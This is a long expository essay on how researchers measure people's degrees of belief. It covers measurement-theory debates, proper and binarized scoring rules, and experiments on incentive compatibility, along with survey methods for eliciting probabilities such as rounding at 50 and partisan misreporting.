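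Günter Trendler, who wrote "Measurement Theory, Psychology and the Revolution That Cannot Happen" (2009), thinks conjoint measurement cannot help. In a 2019 article, discussed in the blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, he argues that we cannot determine amounts of such attributes directly and always need another quantity to indicate them, as the length of a column of mercury indicates temperature. He concludes that conjoint measurement has no advantage over older indirect methods and is practically useless.

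Even Michell disagrees with this. His comment on Trendler, *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019), maintains that conjoint measurement can test whether a psychological attribute is quantitative. In *The cat came back* (2012), a reply to Trendler's earlier article, Markus and Borsboom object that he seems to confuse what must be true for measurement to succeed with what the person measuring must know. Mercury rose with temperature long before anyone could show that equal rises meant equal increases in temperature. A reader of the blog post took Trendler to require that equal amounts of an attribute always produce equal readings, and replied that random error would then make everything unmeasurable, including the electrical quantities that Ohm studied. Trendler's reply to his early critics, *Measurement in psychology*, concentrates on Andrew Kyngdon's suggestion that psychologists may already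 have achieved measurement, which would end the dispute if correct.

Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, distinguishes criticisms of a measurement procedure from criticisms of the attribute it is meant to measure. Someone who suspects that happiness scores rise with the logarithm of happiness is criticising the scores while assuming that happiness is a quantity. The physiologist Johannes von Kries was criticising the attribute when he said that it was "simply unfathomable" what it could mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. Larroulet Philippi finds no version of this second criticism that should make optimists about measurement give up, since they can point to temperature, which took centuries of theory and instrument-making to quantify. But he thinks that it is now up to the optimists to show that the comparison holds.

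Confidence has a better claim to be a quantity than pain does, because we can define "twice as confident" by joining two propositions with "or", and we have no way of joining two pains. In Elliott's view, we also don't have to observe the structure of confidence directly if theories that assume it are successful enough. Whether confidence is a quantity is still an open question, but it can't be the main reason theories have outrun measurement. Outright belief and comparative confidence don't require a quantity, and researchers have not mapped anyone's complete set of beliefs or complete confidence ordering either. Michell's point about Stevens explains more, because people who think they have already measured something will not look for ways to measure it.

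### How the disciplines divided the work

Psychologists who studied judgement mostly wanted to know how well people reason. A typical problem, which Jackson takes from the philosopher Richard Holton, concerns screening for breast cancer. One version gives percentages (1% of women have the disease, and 80% of those who have it will test positive), and the other gives counts (10 women in every 1,000 have it, and 8 of those 10 will test positive). Significantly more people answer correctly with the counts. Because the experimenter supplies the probabilities and knows the right answer, the experiment can test people's reasoning without measuring what they believed beforehand.

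Economists needed beliefs as inputs to models of choice. Luce's main example of applied measurement theory is one such model, a relative of prospect theory. An economist who knows Nora's decision weight for an event can predict her choices among bets on it, and so has little reason to do the extra work of separating her credence from her attitude to risk.

Philosophers worked on norms, and when they turned to data, they often used results others had collected for different purposes. Jonathan Weisberg, for example, used existing research on decision-making, memory and people's desire to settle questions to argue that people have both beliefs and credences. Jackson describes this support as tentative.

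Between these projects, some simple questions went unasked. Jackson lists several that would need little more than a questionnaire:

- How closely do people's stated credences match the bets they accept on the same statements, and when do the two come apart?
- If people say they believe something, can they also say how confident they are? If so, did they already have that confidence or form it when asked?
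- Are people readier to describe their own attitudes in terms of probability than those of a character in a story?
- When do people give an exact figure? Most would for a coin toss, but Jackson says that no amount of thought would give her a credence of 0.648 that her neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry.
- Do people think they can raise or lower their confidence at will? Psychologists have asked this about beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, but Jackson knows of no study that asks it about credences.

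Experimental economists have run tests similar to the first one, so the list partly reflects how little the disciplines read each other's work. Still, it is striking that a handbook introduction to the cognitive science of credence has to propose such elementary studies. The studies would not be conclusive. Jackson warns that they would most directly measure what people think about their own credences, and that someone who declines to give a figure may have no credence or may be unable to detect it.

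### The size of a belief state

All of Jackson's questions can be asked about one proposition at a time, and researchers usually ask them that way. But a belief state contains much more than the answers. Suppose *n* propositions are logically independent, meaning that all 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsity are possible. Coherent credences in these combinations must add up to 1, so the last is fixed by the others, and a full description takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Nora's opinions about rain and her train require three numbers. Ten propositions require 1,023, and twenty require 1,048,575. If each question took ten seconds, Nora would need almost three hours for ten propositions and about four months without sleep for twenty.

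Asking about ten propositions one at a time yields only ten of the 1,023 numbers and leaves out how the person relates the propositions to each other. Suppose Nora's credence is 0.80 in rain and 0.65 in a late train. Her credence in both together could then be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. If it is 0.45, learning that it is raining would lower her credence in a late train to about 0.56, whereas if it is 0.65, her credence would rise to about 0.81, and if it is 0.52, her credence would not change. We therefore can't tell from her first two credences whether she takes rain to be a reason to expect a delay.

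We need fewer numbers if we can assume some structure in Nora's credences. Suppose we can list the ten propositions so that her credence in each depends on at most two earlier ones, and the other earlier ones make no difference once those two are settled. Then 35 numbers are enough: one for the first proposition, two for the second and four for each of the other eight. But we would have to test this substantial assumption about how Nora thinks.

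Coherence is also an assumption, and a model without it needs many more numbers. The four possibilities about rain and the train yield sixteen propositions, counting the contradiction and the tautology, and someone whose credences follow no rule could have a different credence in each. Ten starting propositions yield 2¹⁰²⁴ propositions, a number with 309 digits. Nobody has that many separate opinions, so an accurate model of a person must describe how she produces answers to questions she has never considered, as well as the answers she already has.

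A whole belief state is so large that nobody has measured one, but size does not explain why researchers have also neglected small ones. Three questions would be enough to measure Nora's opinions about the rain and the train if she were coherent and answered without error.

### Where the gap is widest

The gap between theory and measurement can be exaggerated for probabilities. People say things like "there's a 70% chance of rain" without any training, and psychologists and economists have asked for such figures for decades, including in large surveys about what people expect to happen to prices and in their own lives. As early as 1983, Wallsten and Budescu reviewed the research on encoding probabilities. McGrane counts utility theory, which treats credences and values together, as one of two exceptions to the failure of abstract measurement theory. Researchers have plenty of data on single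 credences but much less on how one person's credences depend on one another, and they still dispute what the figures measure.

Beliefs are harder to measure under models that depart from single probabilities. To measure imprecise credences, we might ask Nora for a lowest and a highest figure, but an interval for each proposition leaves out how her opinions are connected, and she may never have thought about where the limits lie. Ranks are hard to elicit because people do not ordinarily say that they disbelieve something to degree 2. A complete ranking of ten propositions and their combinations would also need a rank for each of 1,024 possibilities.

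The AGM model requires us to know both what Nora believes and which beliefs she would give up on a dry morning. To learn the second, we have to either ask her to imagine such a morning or wait for one, and then do the same for every other surprise we want to study. If we wait, each surprise may also change the opinions we were hoping to measure.

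## Can bets and payments reveal what someone believes?

Economists usually measure credences one at a time, and they often pay people for their answers. They look for a payment scheme that is incentive compatible, meaning that Nora does best by stating her actual credence in rain. The payment also gives her a reason to think about the question. Whether a scheme is incentive compatible depends on what Nora wants and how she weighs risks, and economists have tried to assume less about both with each new scheme.

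### Paying for accuracy

The most obvious payment scheme rewards people for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose Nora's credence in rain is 0.8. We ask her for a probability of rain, *q*, and pay her *q* pounds if it rains and 1 − *q* pounds if it stays dry. If she reports 0.8, she can expect 0.8 × 80p + 0.2 × 20p, or 68p. If she reports 1, she gets £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, so she can expect 80p. Under this scheme, anyone who is more than 50% confident of rain can expect the most money by reporting certainty.

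The quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, makes the penalty grow with the square of the error. In one version, Nora gets 1 − (1 − *q*)² pounds if it rains and 1 − *q*² pounds if it stays dry. If her credence is *c*, her expected payment is

*c*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *c*(1 − *c*) − (*q* − *c*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *c* and reduces her expected payment otherwise. With a credence of 0.8, she can expect 84p if she reports 0.8, 83p if she reports 0.7 or 0.9, and 80p if she reports 1.

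A proper scoring rule gives people their highest expected payment when they report the probability they believe. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* gives a general recipe for such rules that goes back to Savage. Each possible report is in effect a bet, and the expected payment from that bet, plotted against Nora's credence, is a straight line. The rule is proper when all these lines are tangents to one convex curve. Many convex curves work, so there are many proper rules. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays according to the logarithm of the probability that Nora gave to whatever happened. Its penalty is unlimited when something she called impossible happens, which makes it awkward to use with real money. The quadratic rule limits the penalties, and a ten-point misreport lowers the expected payment by the same amount whatever the true credence.

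All this assumes that Nora cares only about her average payment. Most people will accept a lower average to reduce their risk, and Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, points out that under the quadratic rule they can remove the risk entirely by reporting equal probabilities. If Nora reports 0.5, she gets 75p whatever the weather. Suppose the value of a payment to her is its square root, so that 25p is worth half as much as £1. She then chooses the *q* that maximises

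0.8√[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + 0.2√(1 − *q*²).

The maximum is at about *q* = 0.74, where 16(1 − *q*)²(1 − *q*²) = *q*³(2 − *q*). By reporting this value instead of her true credence, she gives up 3p if it rains and gains almost 10p if it stays dry. A researcher who assumed she was indifferent to risk would record her credence as 0.74.

Savage suggested making the payments small, since people should care less about risk when only pennies are at stake. Another solution is to measure each person's attitude to risk separately and correct for it. If we knew that Nora valued money by its square root, we could convert her 0.74 back into 0.8. This correction is a simple response model, and it is only as accurate as our estimate of her attitude to risk. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2007), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, describe a wide gap between theorists, who stress the need for such corrections or for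 strong assumptions, and the experimental literature.

### Paying in chances of a prize

We can avoid the problem by offering the same prize on both sides of a comparison. Suppose Nora can choose between a bet that pays £10 if it rains and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning £10. The chance at which she finds the two equally good is her matching probability for rain. If her probability for rain is 0.8, winning £10 is worth *u* to her and winning nothing is worth 0, then the bet is worth 0.8*u* and the ticket is worth its chance of winning times *u*. They are equal when that chance is 0.8, whatever *u* is, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect her matching probability.

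In 2009 the economist Edi Karni described a mechanism that gives people a reason to state their matching probabilities truthfully:

1. Nora reports a probability of rain, *q*.
2. A computer draws a number, *r*, at random between 0 and 1.
3. If *r* is below *q*, she gets £10 if it rains. Otherwise she gets a ticket whose chance of winning £10 is *r*.

If Nora exaggerates and reports 0.9, it matters only when *r* is between 0.8 and 0.9. If *r* is 0.85, for example, she has to bet on rain, which she thinks has an 80% chance, when an honest report would have got her a ticket with an 85% chance. If she reports 0.7 and *r* is 0.75, she gets the ticket when she would rather bet on rain. Economists call this type of scheme a BDM mechanism, after Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who devised one to find out what people would pay for things.

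Karni's mechanism also has a "clock" version, in which the ticket's chance of winning rises until the participant prefers the ticket to the bet. Hao and Houser (2012) compared the two versions in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, and Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, interpret the result as favouring the clock. Experimenters can also present the choices as a price list with 100 rows. Each row offers either £10 if it rains or £10 with a known chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Nora marks the row where she would switch to the known chance, and the computer picks a row at random and gives her what she chose there. Healy argues in *Explaining the BDM* that this method works as long as people never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another on offer, even if they don't maximise expected value.

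The incentive is weak, however. Nora's overall chance of winning is ½[1 + *c*² − (*q* − *c*)²], so reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers it only from 82% to 81.5%. The binarized scoring rule doubles this penalty. It uses the quadratic formula but pays in chances of a prize, so Nora's chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains and 1 − *q*² if it stays dry. Since she can only win or not win, she should want the best overall chance of winning however much she dislikes risk. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) had participants use both this rule and the quadratic one, and found that reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) got the same result when each participant used only one rule.

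Healy points out that the binarized rule assumes more than the price list does. To see that honesty is best under the binarized rule, Nora has to multiply her credence in rain by her chance of winning if it rains, do the same for a dry day, and add the results. This means treating her uncertainty about the weather and the randomness of the lottery as the same kind of thing. With the price list, she only has to make one comparison at a time.

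### Testing the binarized rule

By 2022 the binarized rule was the preferred method in experimental economics. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, list 31 papers that used it and test whether people respond to it as the theory predicts. They recruited students in Pittsburgh and showed them a red urn and a blue urn, each containing five balls, with more red balls in the red urn. They told participants the chance that the red urn would be selected (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), then selected an urn at random. Participants reported how likely they thought it was that the red urn had been selected, for a chance to win $8. They reported again after seeing one ball from the selected urn, and once more after seeing another. Each session had ten rounds.

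For the first report, participants only had to repeat a number that they had just read. With a known chance of 80%, these were some of their options:

| Report | Chance of winning if the urn is red | Chance of winning if it is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

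A participant whose credence in red is 0.8 but who reports 0.7 lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. On average, their chance falls by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Someone who thinks about the two urns separately, or who wants a decent chance either way, may find the trade attractive. Healy shows that every proper rule creates this temptation. For a small move away from the truth, the gain in the unlikely case must be *c*/(1 − *c*) times the loss in the likely one, where *c* is the credence in the likely case. At a credence of 0.8, the gain is four times the loss.

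Danz and colleagues told every group that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, but varied what else they explained. The table gives the percentage of first reports that were false, meaning they differed at all from the known chance. The last two columns leave out rounds in which that chance was 50%.

| What participants learned about the payments | False reports | False, known chance not 50% | Of all such reports, false and towards 50% |
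|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report, on screen | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No further details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| A verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Their chances of winning, after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Their chances of winning, after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

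At the off-centre chances, 80% of reports were truthful when people didn't know the details of the payments, against 47% when they did. False reports in the fully informed group were off by 17 points on average. In that group, 15% of people were truthful in every round, against 50% of the group with no details. One participant explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whatever the outcome. Attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, which is what the theory of the binarized rule implies.

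The evidence that people's reports are pulled towards the centre is less consistent. In the fully informed group, 28.3% of the off-centre reports were false and towards 50%, while 17.2% were false and towards the nearer extreme, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual level. In the last two rounds of the group that learned from feedback, 27.5% were false and towards the nearer extreme, and only 8.7% were false and towards 50%. That group's results support the claim that learning about the incentives makes people less truthful, but not that it draws them to the centre. Better evidence comes from 162 other participants, who chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets without being asked about any belief. Each pair had a red ticket, which counted with a known probability, and a blue ticket, which counted otherwise. The pairs offered the same chances of winning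 as reports under the binarized rule. Most participants didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red ticket counted 20% of the time, 51% chose a pair that matched a report nearer the centre, and 20% chose one that matched a report nearer the extreme.

To see whether such errors could change a study's conclusions, Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition. Participants added two-digit numbers for two minutes, earning 50 cents per correct answer. They then did the same in a four-person tournament that paid only the winner, at $2 per correct answer. For a third round, they chose between the two payment schemes. They also estimated the probability that they had won the tournament. The original study found that men chose the tournament more often than women who had done equally well, partly because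 the men were more confident.

The new version, run online with students in Santa Barbara, reproduced this when participants had no details of how the belief question paid. Men rated their chance of having come first 15 points higher than women with the same performance did. The gap in tournament entry was 26 points, and it fell to 15 after controlling for confidence. When participants could see the payments, the confidence gap was only 4 points, which could easily have been due to chance, and controlling for confidence did not reduce the entry gap (36 points before, 38 after). On their own, these results would suggest that confidence played no part in the entry gap. But the groups were small (74 and 68 people), and the 11-point difference between their confidence gaps, with a standard error of about 8, could also be due to chance.

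### Disagreement about the cause

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original urn data and confirmed the bias, but a reanalysis can't show whether the bias would appear in new data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test with 140 participants but ended up with eight.

Healy and Kagel collected new data and found much less misreporting. They put participants in teams of two who had to agree on an answer by text chat, so that the researchers could read what people thought before they reported it. When a jar held 12 red marbles out of 20, 97% of participants working alone under the binarized rule correctly reported a 60% chance of red, compared with 92% both with the price list and with no payment details. Judging by the chats, teams knowingly misreported their beliefs in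 at most 8 of 671 answers under the binarized rule. However, the known chances in these easy questions were 50% and 60%, and Danz and colleagues had found more false reports at 20% and 80%.

Healy and Kagel also tried the linear scheme that rewards people for claiming certainty. Of the participants working alone, 90% still gave the correct answer of 60%, as did all the teams. If people are honest even when lying pays, their honesty under a proper rule doesn't show that the rule caused it. Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen in Pittsburgh caused some of the errors there, because participants had to click on a slider while the chances of winning changed next to it. Their own participants typed in a number. In a further online experiment, with about 100 people in each of five groups, the results depended on the interface.

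In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared the binarized rule, a BDM mechanism and simply asking people, with no reward for accuracy. Both payment schemes took more time and effort than simply asking. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, and the BDM mechanism also reduced accuracy, but by less. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors than others under the BDM mechanism, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, participants who found the BDM mechanism harder often put in more effort, which improved their answers.

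Across these results, explaining the payments in detail brings little benefit on easy questions and can do harm. Healy and Leo's handbook chapter *Belief Elicitation* (2025) reviews the methods and offers practical advice. Healy's online companion, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends using the price list, explaining it in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, and having people type a number into a box on the decision screen. To measure what someone expects another person to score on a test, it suggests asking for a single guess and paying $10 if the guess is right or close enough. This reveals the score, or narrow range of scores, that the guesser thinks most likely, and unlike asking for the average, it needs no extra assumptions.

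Danz and colleagues also favour coarser questions, and doubt that people have exact probabilities to report. If a theory predicts that someone will act differently once their credence passes 30%, researchers need only ask whether it is above or below 30%, and can then penalise a wrong answer more heavily.

### From urns to ordinary beliefs

Experimenters use known chances because they need to know the right answer, but this makes the test unlike most attempts to measure belief. A participant who reads "80%" can simply copy the number, whereas Nora has no number to copy when we ask about her train and may have to work out her opinion on the spot. The payments could help her more than the participant by giving her a reason to think. They could instead mislead her more, because someone unsure of her own credence may be more willing to settle for a 75% chance of the prize whatever happens.

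Results are mixed for harder questions. In one part of the Pittsburgh experiment, participants had to revise the known chance after seeing a ball. They reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of the intermediate cases if they knew the payments and in 2.9% if they did not. In Healy and Kagel's version, 73% of teams without payment details got the one-ball problem wrong, compared with 60% under the binarized rule and 54% with the price list. However, the teams without details did best on a question about the average result of a spinner. Such errors are also hard to interpret, because a person can reason badly and then report the conclusion honestly.

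Paying people may improve their reports of what they believe others will choose. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared five payment schemes with unpaid answers in a two-player game. They found no differences among the schemes, but paid answers better predicted what the participants themselves did. But Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that people's reports shift with an uninformative default suggested by the question's design. This happened in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations, even with incentives that met the standards Danz and colleagues had proposed.

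People often care about ordinary events, whereas they usually don't care what is drawn from an urn. On the dry morning when a late train would force Nora to take a taxi, her credence that it will be late is 0.25, but money is worth three times as much to her if it is. Suppose £10 is worth 3 to her if the train is late and 1 otherwise. A bet that pays £10 if the train is late is then worth 0.25 × 3, or 0.75. A ticket with a chance *m* of winning £10 whether or not the train is late is worth *m*(0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1), or 1.5*m*. The two are worth the same when *m* is 0.5, so her matching probability is 0.5, the same misleading figure as her betting price. The binarized rule also gives 0.5, because paying in chances of a prize corrects for her attitude to risk but not for her interest in the outcome. Her matching probability also won't equal her credence if she dislikes unknown chances as such.

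Another confounding motive is a preference for control. People prefer a bet that depends on their own ability to an equally good bet on a random device. So a student may bet on passing a test rather than take a ticket with a 70% chance of winning the same prize, even if her credence that she will pass is only 0.65. This effect is a particular concern in research on overconfidence, because the usual schemes could make people who merely like relying on themselves look overconfident. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) propose a method that reduces it in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*.

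Measuring a belief can also change the behaviour that the belief was meant to explain. Healy reviews experiments where people decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In one study, asking participants what they thought others would contribute lowered their own contributions, and in another it raised them. Several studies of other games found no effect. A player could also use the belief question as insurance, by cooperating and then reporting that the other player will probably cheat. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a scoring rule for questions that follow a choice. Under this rule, people do best if they report truthfully and make the same choice they would have made without the question.

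### Beliefs that nobody can check

In every scheme so far, the experimenter has to find out what happened to know what to pay. That rules out many beliefs about the distant past or future, and about what would have happened if things had gone differently. We could not settle a bet on whether the country would be better off today if it had built a high-speed railway in the 1990s.

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed paying people based on how their answers compare with one another's. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

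The scheme works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone begins by thinking it equally likely that 10% or 40% of the population privately favour "yes" on the railway question. If someone who favours "yes" conditionalizes on her own opinion, her credence in the 40% figure rises to 0.8, and she predicts that 34% will say "yes". By the same reasoning, someone who favours "no" predicts 22%.

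If everyone answers honestly and the true share is 40%, the average prediction is about 26%, so "yes" scores log(0.40/0.26), or 0.42. If the true share is 10%, the average prediction is 23% and "yes" scores −0.83. The person who favours "yes" can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.17, for answering "yes", and −0.12 for answering "no". She does better by being honest even though she thinks most people disagree with her.

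As Healy states the theorem, it requires a large number of respondents and shows only that honesty is each person's best policy if everyone else is honest. People would score just as well if everyone reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". The scheme also rewards people for naming the answer they favour, so to measure credences we would have to offer answers such as "60% to 80% likely".

The evidence that such schemes make people more truthful is weak. Respondents can't work out their payments without knowing how everyone else will answer, so they have to take the experimenter's word that honest answers will earn them more. In the Pittsburgh experiment, participants given only that assurance were the most truthful group, so more truthful answers under Prelec's scheme might come from the assurance rather than the scoring. Researchers can't test this with questions that nobody can check, because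 they have neither the facts nor the respondents' private opinions to compare the answers with.

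## How far can people's own reports of confidence be trusted?

Most of what researchers know about ordinary people's credences comes from surveys that don't pay respondents for accuracy. Payment would rarely be practical, because someone would have to find out whether each respondent lost a job or lived to 75. The lack of payment may make little difference. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) reviews comparisons of paid and unpaid answers and finds that unpaid answers do about as well as those given under complex payment schemes, although unpaid respondents may make little effort or adjust their answers to protect their self-image.

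### Agreement, words and percentages

The least precise questions use an agreement scale. Someone who "strongly agrees" that the earth is warming may be almost certain of it, or may be only fairly confident but feel strongly about the subject. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) calls it "goofy" to worry about why the average answer on a climate risk scale is 5.7 and not 7.1. But if one group's average is well above the overall mean and another's is well below it, the two groups probably differ in their underlying attitude. This inference assumes only that stronger attitudes tend to produce higher answers in both groups, and it doesn't measure anyone's credence.

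Some survey questions ask about likelihood directly and have people answer in words. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked workers whether they are "very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely" or "not at all likely" to lose their jobs in the next twelve months. To compare two workers' answers, researchers must assume that "fairly likely" covers the same range of credences for both. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, cites evidence that people interpret such phrases very differently, and suspects that one person may also use the same phrase differently for different events.

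A percent-chance question assumes that people can put their confidence into numbers, and that the numbers mean the same to everyone. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, Manski had an interviewer ask 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, how likely they were to vote, both in words and as a percent chance. Of the 36 who said they would "definitely" vote, most put the chance at 99% or 100%, but one said 80% and another 85%. The ten who said they would "probably" vote gave chances ranging from 40% to 100%, and six of them said 100%. The percentages show differences between people who chose the same word. But unless the six who said 100% chose "probably" out of modesty, they gave their numbers carelessly.

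### Why ask for probabilities?

Economists long avoided asking people to report their expectations, because they trusted what people do and not what they say. Manski replies that economists often can't separate preferences from expectations by observing choices alone, which is the same difficulty Ramsey faced.

Suppose a player has £10 to divide with a stranger, who can accept the offer or leave both of them with nothing. Players often offer half. We can't tell whether an equal offer is generous until we know how likely the player thought each offer was to be accepted, though researchers have taken equal offers as a sign of fairness. A player who cares only about her own money would also offer half if she thought that the chance of acceptance equalled the fraction of the £10 that she offered. She could then expect (*x*/10)(10 − *x*) pounds from an offer of *x* pounds, which is greatest when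 *x* is 5. If she thought instead that the chance of acceptance rose steadily from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an equal split, she would do best to offer £2.50.

Yes-or-no questions about the future don't reveal how likely people think an outcome is. Suppose 60% of voters say they are more likely to vote for Al Gore than for George W. Bush, with no other candidates and everyone sure to vote. Each Gore supporter's chance of voting for him could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and each Bush supporter's anywhere from 0% to 50%. Gore's expected share of the vote is then between 30% and 80%.

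From 1994 to 2002, Manski and Jeff Dominitz put percent-chance questions to Americans by telephone in the Survey of Economic Expectations. Interviewers explained the scale and then began with the chance of rain tomorrow. At least 95% of people typically answered questions about simple events, and most rounded to the nearest 5%, although sceptics had predicted that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. Among 3,561 workers, the average reported chance of losing a job within a year was 14.7%. Half gave a chance of 5% or less, and a quarter gave 20% or more.

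Respondents can report their confidence without using numerals. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* describes a panel study in Malawi in which they place up to ten peanuts on a plate to show how likely they think something is. *Touching beliefs* reports on a touchscreen survey that included questions with known answers. When the true chance of picking a particular ball was 40%, the average answer was 34.5%. About 9% of respondents gave inconsistent answers about their chances of going to market within two days and within two weeks.

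### Predicting deaths and votes

The Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992, asks people for their chance of living to a given age. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, note that the average answers are very close to the probabilities in life tables, and that they vary with smoking, illness and education much as actual mortality does. In *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, Hurd and McGarry followed the study's respondents over time. Those who survived had given themselves chances about 50% higher, on average, than those who died.

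An average can be right because individual errors cancel out, but some of the errors here are systematic. According to *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, many respondents don't allow for yearly death rates rising with age, though their answers still help to predict who will die. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016) found that Dutch respondents' stated chances of reaching various ages implied an average lifespan of 83.6 years, but when respondents named an age directly, the average was 80.2.

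Stated probabilities also help predict events. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite a study in which adolescent girls' estimates of their chance of having chlamydia helped predict their test results, even after researchers accounted for the risk factors the girls had reported. For *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Delavande and Manski questioned an American panel seven times before the election and later asked how its members had voted. The percentages improved on predictions from verbal answers alone. They predicted votes better than the verbal answers did in early August, but the verbal answers did better in late October, perhaps because fewer people were still uncertain by then.

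These results show that people's answers contain information about their futures, but not that "80" expresses a credence of 0.8. If everyone with a credence of 0.9 said 80 and everyone with a credence of 0.6 said 55, the answers would still put people in the right order.

### What does 50 mean?

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied how people round when asked for the percent chance of an event, using the Health and Retirement Study's interviews from 2002 to 2014. Exactly 50 made up 22% of answers about living to 75 and 25% of answers about whether stock funds would rise over the next year, but only 5% of answers about leaving any inheritance. About half the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. People with more education and higher cognitive scores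 rounded less.

An answer of 50 might be a considered estimate, a rounded 40 or 60, or an admission of ignorance, since people also use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. A person's other answers help to tell these apart. Suppose three people all say they have a 50% chance of living to 75, and then answer four more questions:

| Respondent | Other answers | What the 50 probably means |
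|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3, 35, 45, 65 | A credence between 0.475 and 0.525 |
| Ben | 0, 25, 25, 75 | A credence between 0.375 and 0.625 |
| Cara | 50, 50, 50, 50 | Very coarse rounding, or "no idea" |

Ann evidently rounds to the nearest 5 in the middle of the scale, and Ben to the nearest 25. Giustinelli and colleagues use this reasoning to replace each answer with an interval. They had an average of about 107 answers per respondent, and they require at least two fine-grained answers to conclude that someone rounds finely. The method lets rounding differ between health, personal finances and the economy, but not between single questions, so the intervals could still be wrong if Ann rounds more coarsely when the subject is her own death.

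Researchers who ignore rounding can explain behaviour wrongly. If Ben's credence in living to 75 is 0.4 and his neighbour's is 0.6, both may round their answers to 50%. The neighbour may work longer hours because he expects a longer retirement, but a researcher who took the answers literally would have to explain the difference some other way, such as by assuming that the neighbour likes work more.

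Cara's case needs different evidence. Suppose two of her 50s were for the chance that a stock fund will rise at all and the chance that it will rise by more than 20%. Taken literally, these answers imply that she sees no chance of a rise between 0% and 20%, which hardly anyone believes. *What can we learn from the fifties?* points out that researchers can check how informative an answer is by asking a series of such questions with different thresholds.

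Researchers can also ask people what they meant by their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman, in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether that answer was a good estimate or meant that they did not know. Those who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea or that no one could know. People who gave these explanations, whether or not they had answered 50%, also gave probabilities that fitted their reported health less well.

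Changing the answer format reduces the problem. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch respondents to type a percentage or to click on a visual scale from 0 to 100. The scale reduced the use of 50, and also of 0 and 100, especially among people who were less good with numbers. The result held when the researchers rounded all answers to whole numbers, so it wasn't just because exactly 50 is hard to hit with a mouse. Where the two formats differed in how well answers predicted health and behaviour, the scale did slightly better, which suggests that it didn't merely replace the 50s with random clicks.

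### Partisan answers

Survey respondents may knowingly misreport what they believe. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about matters of fact, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president. Some of them may be giving the answer that favors their party instead of the one they believe. In experiments published in 2015, the political scientists John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber found that small payments for correct answers reduced such gaps by more than half. The gaps shrank further when people could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. In the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported that rewarding accuracy roughly halved partisan bias in answers about the economy.

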